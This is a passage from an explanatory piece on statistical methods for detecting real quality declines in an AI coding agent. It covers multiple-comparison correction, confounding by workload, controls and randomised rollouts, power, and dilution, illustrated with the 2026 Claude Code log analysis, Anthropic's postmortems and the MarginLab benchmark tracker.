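Significant effects are exaggerated most in small slices, because only a large observed effect can be significant there. Christie's three largest effects on quality all come from projects started from scratch, a slice with 30 tasks on one model and 33 on the other. Satisfaction with Opus 4.6 was much higher than with the other model in this slice, but slightly lower across all tasks (20.2% against 23.5%).

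### Sample splitting

Selecting metrics and testing them on the same data causes false findings and inflated effect sizes. Sample splitting avoids this by dividing the data in two. The operator searches one part freely, writes down a short list of metrics, and tests only those on the other part. Because the second part played no role in the choice, its p-values need correcting only for the length of the list, however long the search was, and the search does not inflate its effect sizes.

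Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for ways that a change to a model has altered its behaviour. They give the old and new models the same prompts. For each group of related prompts, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. A second model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, then scores fresh answers by how well they fit the description, and the researchers apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the resulting p-values. After an edit to one model's stored knowledge, about 41 of 135 proposed differences passed. Many of these were faint, and on average the scores ranked an answer from the model the description was meant to fit above one from the other model only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

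They also put all the answers to any one prompt in the same part, since near-identical answers in both parts would leak information from the search into the test. For the coding agent, the equivalent is to keep all the data from each session, and preferably from each developer, in the same part. Rerunning an analysis on a subset of the original data doesn't count as a split. Christie repeated the overall tests without eight projects that both models had worked on, and all 15 listed findings held up. This shows that the findings don't depend on those projects, but the remaining tasks had already contributed to the original results.

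When the operator knows the number of candidates, splitting the data gains little power over a Bonferroni correction. Suppose the operator splits the sessions in half and tests eight metrics on the second half. The p-value limit rises from 0.05/480 to 0.05/8, but with half the sessions, a metric needs almost exactly the same true effect to pass as it would under Bonferroni on the full data. Splitting has two advantages: selection doesn't inflate the effect sizes measured on the second half, and the operator can search the first half in ways that make the comparisons impossible to count, such as having an agent read transcripts.

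An operator of a live system can often avoid this drawback by choosing metrics on last month's sessions and testing them on next month's. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) applies the same idea to research that uses language models as instruments. Writing down an analysis plan in advance gives little protection when the researcher can already run the model, look at the result and revise the plan, but committing to run the plan on a model that doesn't exist yet protects against this. Sessions that haven't happened yet can't influence the choice of metrics, although testing the same list again every month also adds comparisons.

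### Does strict correction hide real declines?

The main objection to correcting for multiple comparisons, and a fair one, is that missing a real decline can do more harm than a false alarm. In the interruption example, a true 2-point rise has about a 53% chance of passing with no correction, and about a 2% chance with Bonferroni over 480 metrics. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that this loss of power has led many practitioners to ignore multiplicity altogether.

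But most of the loss comes from testing 480 metrics at once, and the operator can test fewer. With eight metrics fixed in advance, the chance of catching the same rise is about 23%. That is still poor, and more sessions would help more than any choice of correction. The operator can also keep the other 472 metrics on an exploratory list, using Benjamini-Hochberg at a lenient 10% or 20%, and apply a strict limit to anything that wakes an engineer or triggers a rollback. Keeping the lists separate means the 472 don't make the correction on the eight stricter.

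Dropping the correction would not make real declines easier to find either, because it would add about 24 false findings to every search of the 480, and an engineer who had investigated most of those would probably not look hard at the next finding. The objection does show that a metric that fails a strict test may still have changed. Christie's alignment score missed the limit for 529 tests but would have passed the limit for 11, and it is sensible to retest a result like that on new sessions.

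## Telling a decline from a change in workload

Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms caused by chance, but a metric can also move because of a confounder, something other than quality that changed at the same time. More data doesn't solve this problem, because in a larger sample the confounder's effect looks just as statistically significant as a real decline.

### How a metric moves when quality doesn't

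Suppose developers give the coding agent two kinds of task. Each investigation takes 24 file reads and 2 edits, and each routine change takes 20 reads and 10 edits. Most tasks are investigations in February and routine changes in March.

| | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | 80 | 20 |
| Routine changes | 20 | 80 |
| File reads | 2,320 | 2,080 |
| Edits | 360 | 840 |
| Reads per edit | 6.4 | 2.5 |

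The agent behaves identically on each kind of task, yet reads per edit fall by about 60%.

A metric can also change because users change. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) describes a theory that people who complained about Claude were getting used to what had once felt magical, so they noticed its flaws more. Publicity also affects the number of complaints. VentureBeat reported that screenshots of one complaint about Claude Code spread widely on X on April 11, 2026, so complaint counts after that date partly reflected how many people had seen the screenshots.

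Logging can change too, as when a program deletes old records or starts writing them differently. A software update can also change how the agent works without making the work worse. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a sub-agent runs in a separate context and the parent agent doesn't see its tool calls. If an update handed more of the reading to sub-agents, a count of reads from the parent's log would fall even if the whole system read just as much.

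### The Claude Code log analysis

All four problems arose in a widely read analysis from April 2026. Ben Vanik, who works on compilers and graphics-chip drivers, had Claude analyse his own Claude Code logs. Stella Laurenzo, a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD, filed the result as a public bug report, and Vanik also posted it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). The analysis covers January 30 to April 1 and draws on 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). There were fewer sessions than files because Claude Code gives each sub-agent its own file, as ai-agents-metrics found when checking retry counts.

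| Metric | "Good" (Jan 30–Feb 12) | "Transition" (Feb 13–Mar 7) | "Degraded" (Mar 8–23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits without a recent read of the file | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |

A script that looked for phrases such as "should I continue?" also caught the agent using them 173 times after March 8 and never before. Claude attributed the decline to the model reasoning less, probably because Anthropic was rationing reasoning. It also wrote that the decline "correlates precisely" with a change that hid the reasoning text from the logs.

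### What else changed in the logs

Vanik's own work changed a great deal. In February he ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of a compiler project. In early March he moved to five to ten or more sessions at once across ten projects, including a multi-agent system called Bureau that accounted for a quarter of March's requests. Logged requests to the model rose from 1,498 in February to 119,341 in March, although he typed about as many prompts in each month (5,608 and 5,701).

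Claude's analysis attributes part of this 80-fold rise to scaling up and the rest to wasted work by a worse model. But the February figure is almost certainly incomplete, because it shows only 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, and each prompt normally triggers at least one request. The analysis flags January's request count as incomplete but not February's. Vanik says that Claude deleted most of his January logs, and he later warned that Claude Code deletes old logs automatically unless the user changes a setting. If the deletions also removed some February sessions, the remaining ones may not be typical.

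The good period, which serves as the baseline, also has only about one-thirteenth as many edits as the degraded period, and those edits may come from only a few tasks. Its 72 edits without a recent read were 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,160 edits, compared with about 14,900 in the degraded period. Logged edits per day rose from about 80 in the good period to about 620 in the transition. Either the earlier logs are missing a lot of work, or Vanik's agents went from mostly reading code to mostly writing it just as reads per edit fell.

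Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, within or close to the good period, and the analysis doesn't separate sessions by model. In Christie's logs, Opus 4.6 used extended thinking less often than Opus 4.5, so the change of model may explain some of the shift in Vanik's metrics.

### Testing each metric

Reads per edit fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, when, by Vanik's account, the agent was working well. A metric that can fall by 70% while the agent is working well can't identify a decline on its own. The best argument against a pure workload explanation is that the ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, about two weeks before Vanik scaled up. The scale-up can't explain that part of the fall, but a shift from reading to writing within the same projects still could.

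Edits without a recent read sound more clearly bad, but the count depends on what "recent" means, which the analysis doesn't define. Instructions for a third-party version of the editing tool, published on Docs.rs, require the agent to read a file at least once in a conversation before editing it. If Claude Code enforced that rule, many of the flagged edits probably followed a read that was too early to count as recent. Ten edits in a row to one file would then raise the count even if the agent had read the file carefully first. Long sessions and large rewrites would also raise it.

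The analysis gives no installation date for the script that counts stop phrases, so the count may be zero before March 8 only because the script didn't exist. Even if it was installed earlier, Vanik wrote it in response to specific incidents and added each phrase after seeing the agent use it, so it would match the bad weeks best. Running the finished script over February's surviving transcripts would have been fairer, though still biased towards the later phrases.

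The daily catches add up to 176 and the categories to 149, but the stated total is 173. One day had 43 catches, and several had none. The script also counts any message containing "pre-existing" as an attempt to dodge responsibility, because Vanik's rule is that all tests passed before the agent started. With ten agents working at once on related code, an agent that blames a failure on earlier changes is more likely to be right.

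Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls rose 12-fold between the good period and the last days of March. Vanik reports that he gave up running many sessions at once after March 8 and went back to supervising one. People interrupt agents they are watching, so closer supervision would raise the rate even if the agent made the same mistakes. If he supervised more closely because the results were bad, the rise is still a sign of trouble, but it overstates how much the agent changed.

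Two other figures rest on very little data. Claude concluded that Anthropic was allocating reasoning according to load, because the median length of the signature attached to each thinking block varied 8.8-fold across the hours of the day in the later period, compared with 2.6-fold before. The highest value, at 1 a.m., comes from 13 blocks, and the next highest, at 6 a.m., comes from 50. Without those two hours the range is 988 to 2,616 characters, again 2.6-fold. The other figure is a 642% rise in the word "simplest" in Vanik's prompts. That is about four uses before March 8 and 19 after, calculated from the published rates and word counts. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the incident, reports this figure as a rise in the model's own use of the word, but the model's use rose much less, from 2.7 to 4.7 times per 1,000 tool calls.

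The estimate of reasoning length is stronger. After March 12 the logs no longer contained the reasoning text, but each block still had its signature, a string of characters. In 7,146 blocks where Vanik had both, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, concludes from Anthropic's documentation that the signature contains the model's reasoning in encrypted form, which would explain the correlation. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month, and was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after the text disappeared. The calibration can't be checked after March 12 because there is no text to compare. These numbers also undermine Claude's main claim, since most of the fall came before the text was hidden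 and the estimate barely changed when it was.

### Boris Cherny's reply

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, replied to the bug report and reposted his reply on Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the reasoning text changed only the interface and didn't affect how much the model reasoned. He named two other changes that could have reduced its reasoning. On February 9, with Opus 4.6, Claude Code began using adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason. On March 3, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which governs how much work the model does on a request, from high to medium. Users could reverse both changes.

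Cherny was probably right about the hidden text. But he offered both adaptive thinking and the lower effort setting as explanations for a fall that had occurred by late February. The lower effort setting came in March, so only adaptive thinking fits the date. He also warned that a model analysing transcripts with the reasoning removed might assume that no reasoning had happened. That is sensible advice for log analysis in general, but Vanik's estimates of reasoning length didn't rely on the text being visible.

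Vanik replied under Cherny's post that he was using maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off, but he didn't say when he had made these changes. If he had used those settings throughout, neither default would have applied to him and his data would need another explanation.

Another user then gave Cherny the identifiers of five bad sessions. Cherny found that every request in them had used high effort, so the lower default had not caused the problem. The model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, and had been correct on the turns where it reasoned deeply. He suggested switching off adaptive thinking as a temporary fix. The same user tried this and reported similarly poor results, while *Thinking Depth Regression* mentions a user who saw no invented facts in 20 hours after making the change. Neither report had a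 comparison group. Cherny's finding is stronger because the good and bad turns came from the same sessions. However, five sessions chosen for being bad can't be used to estimate how often the problem occurs, and the questions on the good and bad turns might have differed in difficulty or in other ways.

### Anthropic's postmortem

On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

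| Change | Dates | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Less latency, weaker work |
| Bug in clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetful and repetitive agent |
| Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

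Cherny had dated the effort change to March 3. Anthropic's tests had found that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay on most tasks. The loss could have been larger on work like Vanik's, which included unsupervised runs of more than 30 minutes.

The bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Claude Code was supposed to discard the old reasoning once when the user returned, but it kept discarding reasoning on every later turn, so the model lost its record of why it had made earlier edits. Anthropic's reviewers, automated tests and staff all missed the bug. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

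The word limit passed several weeks of internal testing. After the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the word limit. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or give an uncertainty range. One drop among several evaluations could be chance, though the same drop on two models makes that less likely.

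According to Anthropic, the separate schedules made the combined effect look like broad, inconsistent degradation, and the early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. The API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model, was not affected. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* that executives at first attributed the complaints to announced changes in latency and token use.

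### Comparing the timelines

Vanik's weekly figures can be set beside the dates of the changes.

| Change | Reads per edit, week before | Reads per edit, week after |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive thinking, February 9 | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| Lower default effort, March 3 or 4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Reasoning text hidden, March 5 to 12 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Idle-session bug, March 26 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Word limit, April 16 | logs had ended | logs had ended |

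Vanik was right that something had got worse in March. The decline he measured after the effort change is in the expected direction, because Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises users to raise the effort level when Claude skips a file, fails to run the tests or abandons a change partway through, and his metrics count much the same behaviours.

His logs can't show any effect of the word limit, which began two weeks after they ended. They overlap with the idle-session bug for only seven days, and the bug may not have affected his sessions if the display change that suppressed it was the one that hid his reasoning text. So the effort change is the only one of Anthropic's three causes that could explain most of the decline in March. It can't explain the decline in February, and about two-thirds of the fall in reads per edit between early February and the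 end of March had happened by the week of February 23.

That early fall is still unexplained. Adaptive thinking and Opus 4.6 both arrived around the time it began, but the amount and perhaps the kind of logged work changed at about the same time. Anthropic's postmortem covers complaints from March onwards and doesn't mention adaptive thinking as a cause. It neither confirms nor rules out a decline in February.

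Checking dates would also have prevented a mistake in the blog post *Thinking Depth Regression*. In April, the developer Sean Swanson analyzed 119,866 API calls made since January and found that in early March Claude Code had started keeping much of its cached text for five minutes instead of an hour, which can make users hit their limits sooner. *Thinking Depth Regression* later treats Anthropic's idle-session bug as the real cause. But Swanson's logs changed on March 6, and the bug arrived on March 26. An Anthropic employee had already confirmed that the March 6 change was deliberate. Both could have made users hit their limits sooner, at different times.

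The same blog post describes a problem with relying on a vendor's telemetry. Users who switched telemetry off also lost access to some experimental settings, which left them with the five-minute cache. Anthropic's telemetry therefore missed users whose system differed slightly from that of the users it recorded.

### Matching on task type and size

The simplest remedy is to compare like with like. An operator sorts tasks by type, calculates the metric for each type and combines the results using the baseline's mix of work:

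$$M_{\text{adj}} = \sum_s w_s\, m_s$$

Here $m_s$ is the latest reads per edit for task type $s$, and $w_s$ is that type's share of edits in the baseline period. In the invented example, investigations made up 160 of February's 360 edits, so the weights are 0.44 for investigations and 0.56 for routine changes. If the agent hasn't changed, the adjusted figure for March is 0.44 × 12 + 0.56 × 2 = 6.4, the same as February.

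Suppose instead that the agent did read less in March, with 9 reads per edit on investigations and 1.5 on routine changes. The raw ratio would fall from 6.4 to 1.9, but the adjusted ratio would fall only to 4.8. About 1.6 points of the raw fall would then come from the agent and the rest from the change in tasks.

Matching can remove most of a large difference. ai-agents-metrics' *Naive practice-effectiveness split is size-confounded* compared one developer's Claude Code threads with and without a code review. The median thread with a review used 20 times as many tokens as the median thread without one, because developers ask for reviews of large changes. The project then grouped a bigger set of 160 threads by number of messages, and compared threads that used any of several practices, including code review, with threads that used none. In the four groups covering up to 200 messages, threads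 with a practice used 2.3 to 2.9 times as many tokens. Among the longest threads they used 1.1 times as many, though that group had only ten threads on each side. The two analyses aren't exactly comparable, because the 20-fold figure comes from the smaller set and from reviews alone.

Matching on the number of messages can hide a decline. If the agent gets worse and needs 80 messages for a job that used to take 30, that job will look normal next to the larger ones it is matched with. An operator should match on facts that are settled before the agent starts, such as the project, the type of request and the size of the codebase. Vanik could have calculated weekly reads per edit for one compiler project, which would have excluded Bureau and the other new projects. Matching still can't adjust for anything the log doesn't record, and the log usually doesn't record how difficult a task is. A developer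 may well bring harder problems to an agent after a month of good results.

### Running fixed tasks every day

An operator can rule out a change in workload by giving the agent the same tasks every day, with the same starting code and settings. A public tracker does this for Claude Code. A lasting drop in the pass rate must then come from the system or from the equipment that runs the tests.

Scores from two runs can be compared only if the runs used the same tasks. BeInCrypto reported that BridgeMind, which runs a coding benchmark, had declared Opus 4.6 "nerfed" after its accuracy on a test of made-up facts dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week. Critics objected that the two runs had used different sets of tasks.

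Nolan's article cites figures from the security company Veracode as evidence of a recent decline in Anthropic's tools. In Veracode's tests, Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These nearly identical figures suggest that the models were no worse on these tasks. Veracode also compared models, not Claude Code before and after March. Nolan quotes the head of another security firm, TrustedSec, as having measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but the article doesn't describe the tasks or the comparison.

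A fixed set of tasks can miss faults that appear only under conditions it doesn't reproduce. A script that runs each task straight through would never leave a session idle for an hour, so it wouldn't trigger the idle-session bug. A test that calls the model through the API would miss all three of Anthropic's faults. The test also has to use the version that customers have. Anthropic's staff often used a different build of Claude Code, and the company says more of them will now use the public one.

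### Comparing with unchanged traffic

A change often affects only some users, and the others can act as a control group. Suppose developers interrupt 10% of the coding agent's sessions before an update lowers the default effort and 14% afterwards. Some developers had already chosen high effort themselves, so the update didn't affect them, and their rate rose from 10% to 11% over the same weeks. The rise in the control group is probably due to something that affected everyone, such as harder tasks before a deadline. Subtracting it gives the estimated effect of the update:

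$$(14 - 10) - (11 - 10) = 3 \text{ points}$$

Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. The two groups don't need to start with the same rate, but the method assumes that their rates would have changed by the same amount without the update. An operator can check whether the rates moved together in the months before the update. The assumption would fail if the developers who choose high effort had also just started a difficult project.

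The control group makes the estimate less precise because its rate is also uncertain. With 2,000 independent sessions in each group and period, the 95% interval for the 3-point effect runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points. The before-and-after difference of 4 points has a narrower interval, from 2 to 6, but it includes the effect of the deadline.

Anthropic had the information for such a comparison, since Cherny could see the effort setting for each request. API customers were another possible control group, though their tasks may be very different from those of Claude Code users.

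Vanik's logs also contained a natural control. Anthropic hid the reasoning text in stages, and 25% of the reasoning blocks in his logs were hidden on March 7 and 58% on March 8. If hiding the text had made the agent worse, sessions with hidden reasoning should have had fewer reads per edit than other sessions on the same day. Claude's analysis doesn't include this comparison, which would have controlled for almost every change in his work between February and March.

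### Randomised rollout

The most reliable remedy is to choose at random which users get a change to the system. If Anthropic had given medium effort to a random half of developers and kept the rest on high, both halves would have brought similar tasks on average, even in ways that nobody had recorded. Any later gap between them beyond chance would have come from the setting. That gap could be an improvement or a decline, so the operator would still need a metric that measures quality.

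The operator should randomise by developer rather than by session, because a developer who has a bad session with the new version may be more impatient in a later session with the old one. The analysis should also treat each developer as one unit.

Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and longer trial periods, which it calls soak periods, for any change that might make Claude less capable. A gradual rollout gives a fair comparison only if the early group is random and another group stays on the old version throughout. If volunteers went first, the comparison would be between enthusiasts and everyone else. Several rollouts can run at once if each uses its own random assignment. This also makes it possible to separate the effects of overlapping changes, such as the lower effort setting and the idle-session bug, which overlapped from March 26 to April 7.

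Customers can randomise the settings they control, though not a vendor's rollout. Vanik could have randomly turned adaptive thinking on or off before each task and compared the results after a few weeks. That would have tested the main suspected cause of the apparent decline in February on his own projects. To detect a change by Anthropic that affected both settings at once, he would still have needed a fixed set of tasks and a record of the agent's earlier results on them.

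## How small a decline a metric can detect

Even a fair comparison can miss a decline if it uses too few runs. The statistical power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The smallest detectable decline is the smallest one the test detects with that probability. When a metric shows no significant change, an operator can conclude only that any decline was probably smaller than this.

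### Power and sample size

Suppose an agent's pass rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$. The number of runs needed in each period to detect the fall is

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a test with a 5% false positive rate, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power. The observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as significant. If the true gap were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50%. If the true gap were 0.84 standard errors larger, the power would be 80%.

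The term in square brackets is the noise in individual pass-or-fail results. The denominator is the gap squared, so detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many runs.

For a fall from 58% to 54%, the noise term is 0.2436 + 0.2484 = 0.492, and

$$n = \frac{7.85 \times 0.492}{0.04^2} \approx 2{,}400$$

A one-sided test, which looks only for falls, replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and needs about 1,900 runs.

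### MarginLab's daily tracker

The company MarginLab runs the public Claude Code tracker mentioned earlier. Every day, the tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. It always uses the latest Claude Code release and the strongest available model, according to qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. In January 2026 that model was Opus 4.5, and the baseline pass rate was 58%.

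At 50 runs a day, the 95% interval for the daily score of an agent that averages 58% is $\pm 1.96\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42/50}$, or about 14 points. The agent could therefore score from 44% to 72% on a given day without having declined. Detecting a fall to 54% takes 2,400 runs, or 48 days, and the baseline takes another 48 days.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the changes that the tracker treated as significant after it moved to a newer model. The last column below shows the formula's results for two periods of equal length, starting from 58%.

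| Runs | Change the tracker treats as significant | Smallest fall detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (a day) | 13.8 points | 27 points |
| 350 (a week) | 4.8 points | 10.5 points |
| 1,400 (four weeks) | 2.3 points | 5.3 points |

The two columns differ for two reasons. First, a true fall equal to the significance limit is detected only about half the time. Second, the tracker's limits seem to treat the baseline as exact, but a baseline measured on the same number of runs is as noisy as the new result.

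In late January 2026, a Hacker News post reported that the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about 4% over the previous month. A co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of real software fixes, replied that much of the movement could come from running only 50 tasks once a day, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would produce 1,500 to 3,000 runs a day, as many as the tracker collects in one or two months.

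In another Hacker News exchange, someone who appears to be the tracker's maker put the API cost of the existing 50 runs at $100 to $150 a day, which implies $3,000 to $9,000 a day for the larger design. The same person agreed that the daily intervals were "quite large and not super useful" and said the weekly figures were more sensitive.

The SWE-bench co-author also listed overloaded servers at Anthropic as a source of noise. Other commenters objected that a tracker should measure this, because users get the worse answers too. They have a point, but a test that runs once a day reflects the load at only one time of day. Several runs spread over the day would help separate a lasting decline from a busy hour.

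### Was the January drop real?

The tracker drew a 95% interval around each pass rate. One commenter objected that it seemed to check only whether the other value fell outside this interval, which ignores the uncertainty in that value. If the 58% baseline were exact, a month of 1,500 runs would make any drop over about 2.5 points significant. If the baseline came from a single week, the drop would have to exceed 5.8 points, so a 4-point drop would no longer trigger an alert. The baseline needs roughly 1,000 runs, or 20 days, for a 4-point drop to be significant.

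Commenters couldn't tell where the baseline came from. The published graph began on January 8, about three weeks before the alert, which is too short a time to include both a 20-day baseline and a month of later results. The tracker may have had older runs that the graph didn't show. If it didn't, the evidence for a decline was weaker than the label "statistically significant" implied. The tracker also reported significant differences over a day, a week or a month, and checking three periods made a false alarm more likely.

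Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, wrote in the thread that the team had introduced a problem in the harness (the software around the model) on January 26 and rolled it back on January 28. This probably explains little of the month's drop. A four-point drop over 1,500 runs is 60 extra failures, and the tracker ran at most 150 tasks on those three days. To account for the whole drop, the pass rate on those days would have had to fall from 58% to about 18%, and nobody in the thread described a collapse like that. One commenter, arguing against a deliberate downgrade, described the line as going up and down.

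The tracker could not have confirmed the fault either. Even with an exact baseline, 100 runs over two days would give the test 80% power only if the pass rate fell by about 14 points or more.

The drop could also have come from the machines that run the tests. When Anthropic ran another coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, on its own cluster, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors in the containers that hosted them, most of them unrelated to the model. If the same errors began to affect a tracker with a 58% pass rate, the rate would fall to about 54.5%, a drop nearly as large as the one in the January alert. A tracker should therefore log these failures separately and keep memory and time limits constant.

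### Comparing each task with itself

MarginLab modelled its results as Bernoulli trials, which assumes that every run has the same chance of success. If the tracker used the same 50 tasks every day, as the SWE-bench co-author understood, this model overstates the noise, because some tasks are much easier than others and their results hardly vary.

Suppose Claude Code always solves 20 of the tasks, never solves 12 and solves the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but only those 18 tasks add noise. The daily interval shrinks from 14 points either way to about 8, and detecting a fall to 54% takes just under 900 runs per period, or 18 days instead of 48.

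An operator can detect smaller declines by pairing results, which compares each task only with itself. The operator subtracts each task's earlier pass rate from its later one, then averages the differences. *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7 point regression*, the software company Basedash's account of its own tests, found that differences in task difficulty had dominated its original comparison and that pairing cancelled them.

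Basedash then estimates the uncertainty by resampling, using the bootstrap. It groups tasks that share a hidden answer or are variants of one another, and treats each group as one piece of evidence. It draws groups at random, draws runs at random within each task, and records the average paired difference. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recorded differences form the confidence interval. Basedash fixes the random seed so that an agent rerunning the comparison on the same two experiments always gets the same interval.

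Runs can also be paired by random seed instead of by task. *How it works*, from the documentation for the benchmarking tool pybench, describes running the old and new code with the same seeds and testing the differences, which takes far fewer seeds than comparing two separate samples. Customers usually can't fix the seed of a hosted model, so pairing by task is the practical choice for a tracker like MarginLab's.

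The tracker measures performance only on its 50 tasks, however often it repeats them. If an update made Claude Code worse at database migrations and none of the tasks involved one, more runs wouldn't reveal the decline.

### Dilution

A fault that affects a small share of requests can be severe for the people who make them and still barely change the average. If a share $f$ of requests each lose $d$ points of success, the average falls by $f \times d$. The number of runs needed to detect a fall is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so an equally severe fault that affects a tenth as many requests takes about a hundred times as many runs to detect.

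Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults of this kind, which overlapped in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Started | What happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens | From September 4 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | Servers using Google's TPU chips sometimes favoured tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code | September 2 |
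| Compiler bug | August 25 | New code for choosing tokens exposed a bug that could discard the most probable one | September 4 and 12 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change to Anthropic's load balancing on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

Anthropic didn't publish how much worse the misrouted answers were. The calculation below assumes that the success rate falls from 58% to 8% on affected requests and stays at 58% on all others.

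| Share of requests affected | Average success rate | Requests needed per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (first weeks) | 57.6% | 239,000 |
| 16% (worst hour) | 50% | 600 |

The operator also needs to know whether each of those requests succeeded. Anthropic serves millions of users, so it could easily find 239,000 requests, but labelling them would be hard. The assumed 50-point loss is also generous. If misrouted requests lost only 10 points, detecting the fault at a 0.8% share would take about 6 million requests per period. The figure of 600 is also optimistic, because the 16% share describes a single hour and the average over a whole day would be lower.

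### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the bugs

Before a release, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also did spot checks and deployed changes to a small "canary" group first. Anthropic says these evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding agent that writes a syntax error can notice and fix it, so it still passes the task even though the answer took longer and the user saw the mistake.

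Anthropic also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Scores from a small canary group are noisy too. With 1,000 scored requests before the change and 1,000 after it, the smallest fall detectable with 80% power would be about six points, fifteen times the fall calculated above for the routing error in its first weeks.

User reports didn't quickly reveal the cause either. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Early complaints were hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback, as they were again in the spring 2026 incidents. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to the load-balancing change made that day. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those users hadn't submitted as feedback.

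The compiler bug would have been hard to catch even with a larger sample. It appeared only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations, and its behaviour changed with unrelated factors such as whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

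Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. Live tests could have encountered the routing error, which a test on a correctly configured server would have missed. But if a live test had sent requests at random, only about 0.8% of them would have been misrouted in early August, so it would have needed the same 239,000 results to detect the fall in the average.

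### Slicing

Slicing undoes dilution by grouping the affected requests. If the log records which type of server handled each request, an operator can compare short requests on the million-token servers with short requests elsewhere. Under the same assumption, the first group succeeds 8% of the time and the second 58%. The formula gives a required sample of only about ten requests in each group, although it is rough at such small sizes. Because 0.8% of requests are misrouted, collecting ten of them takes about 1,250 requests overall, compared with 239,000 when averaging over all traffic.

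Each slice adds a comparison, so the operator has to correct for the number of slices. With 50 slices, the Bonferroni limit falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and the number of misrouted requests needed for detection rises from ten to about 22. Collecting that many takes about 2,750 requests overall, which is worthwhile when the slice isolates the fault.

Less precise slices still help. If a slice contains every affected request, the total traffic needed to detect the decline shrinks roughly in proportion to the slice's share of traffic. For example, if all the misrouted requests fall within one tenth of the traffic, they make up 8% of that slice, and its success rate drops from 58% to 54%. Detecting that drop takes 2,400 requests from the slice, or 24,000 overall.

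Slicing traffic by something unrelated to the fault makes the fault harder to detect. If the operator divides traffic into five equal task types and the fault hits all of them equally, each type still needs 239,000 requests of its own. Slicing by platform would not have worked well for the routing error either. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, which would take about 4.7 million requests to detect under the same assumption.

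Customers can't see which server handled a request, but they can group requests by user or session. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. An operator could therefore look for a rise in sessions with several failures in a row, even if the average success rate had hardly changed. Sticky routing also clusters failures, so any test that treats requests as independent will need more data than the figures above suggest.

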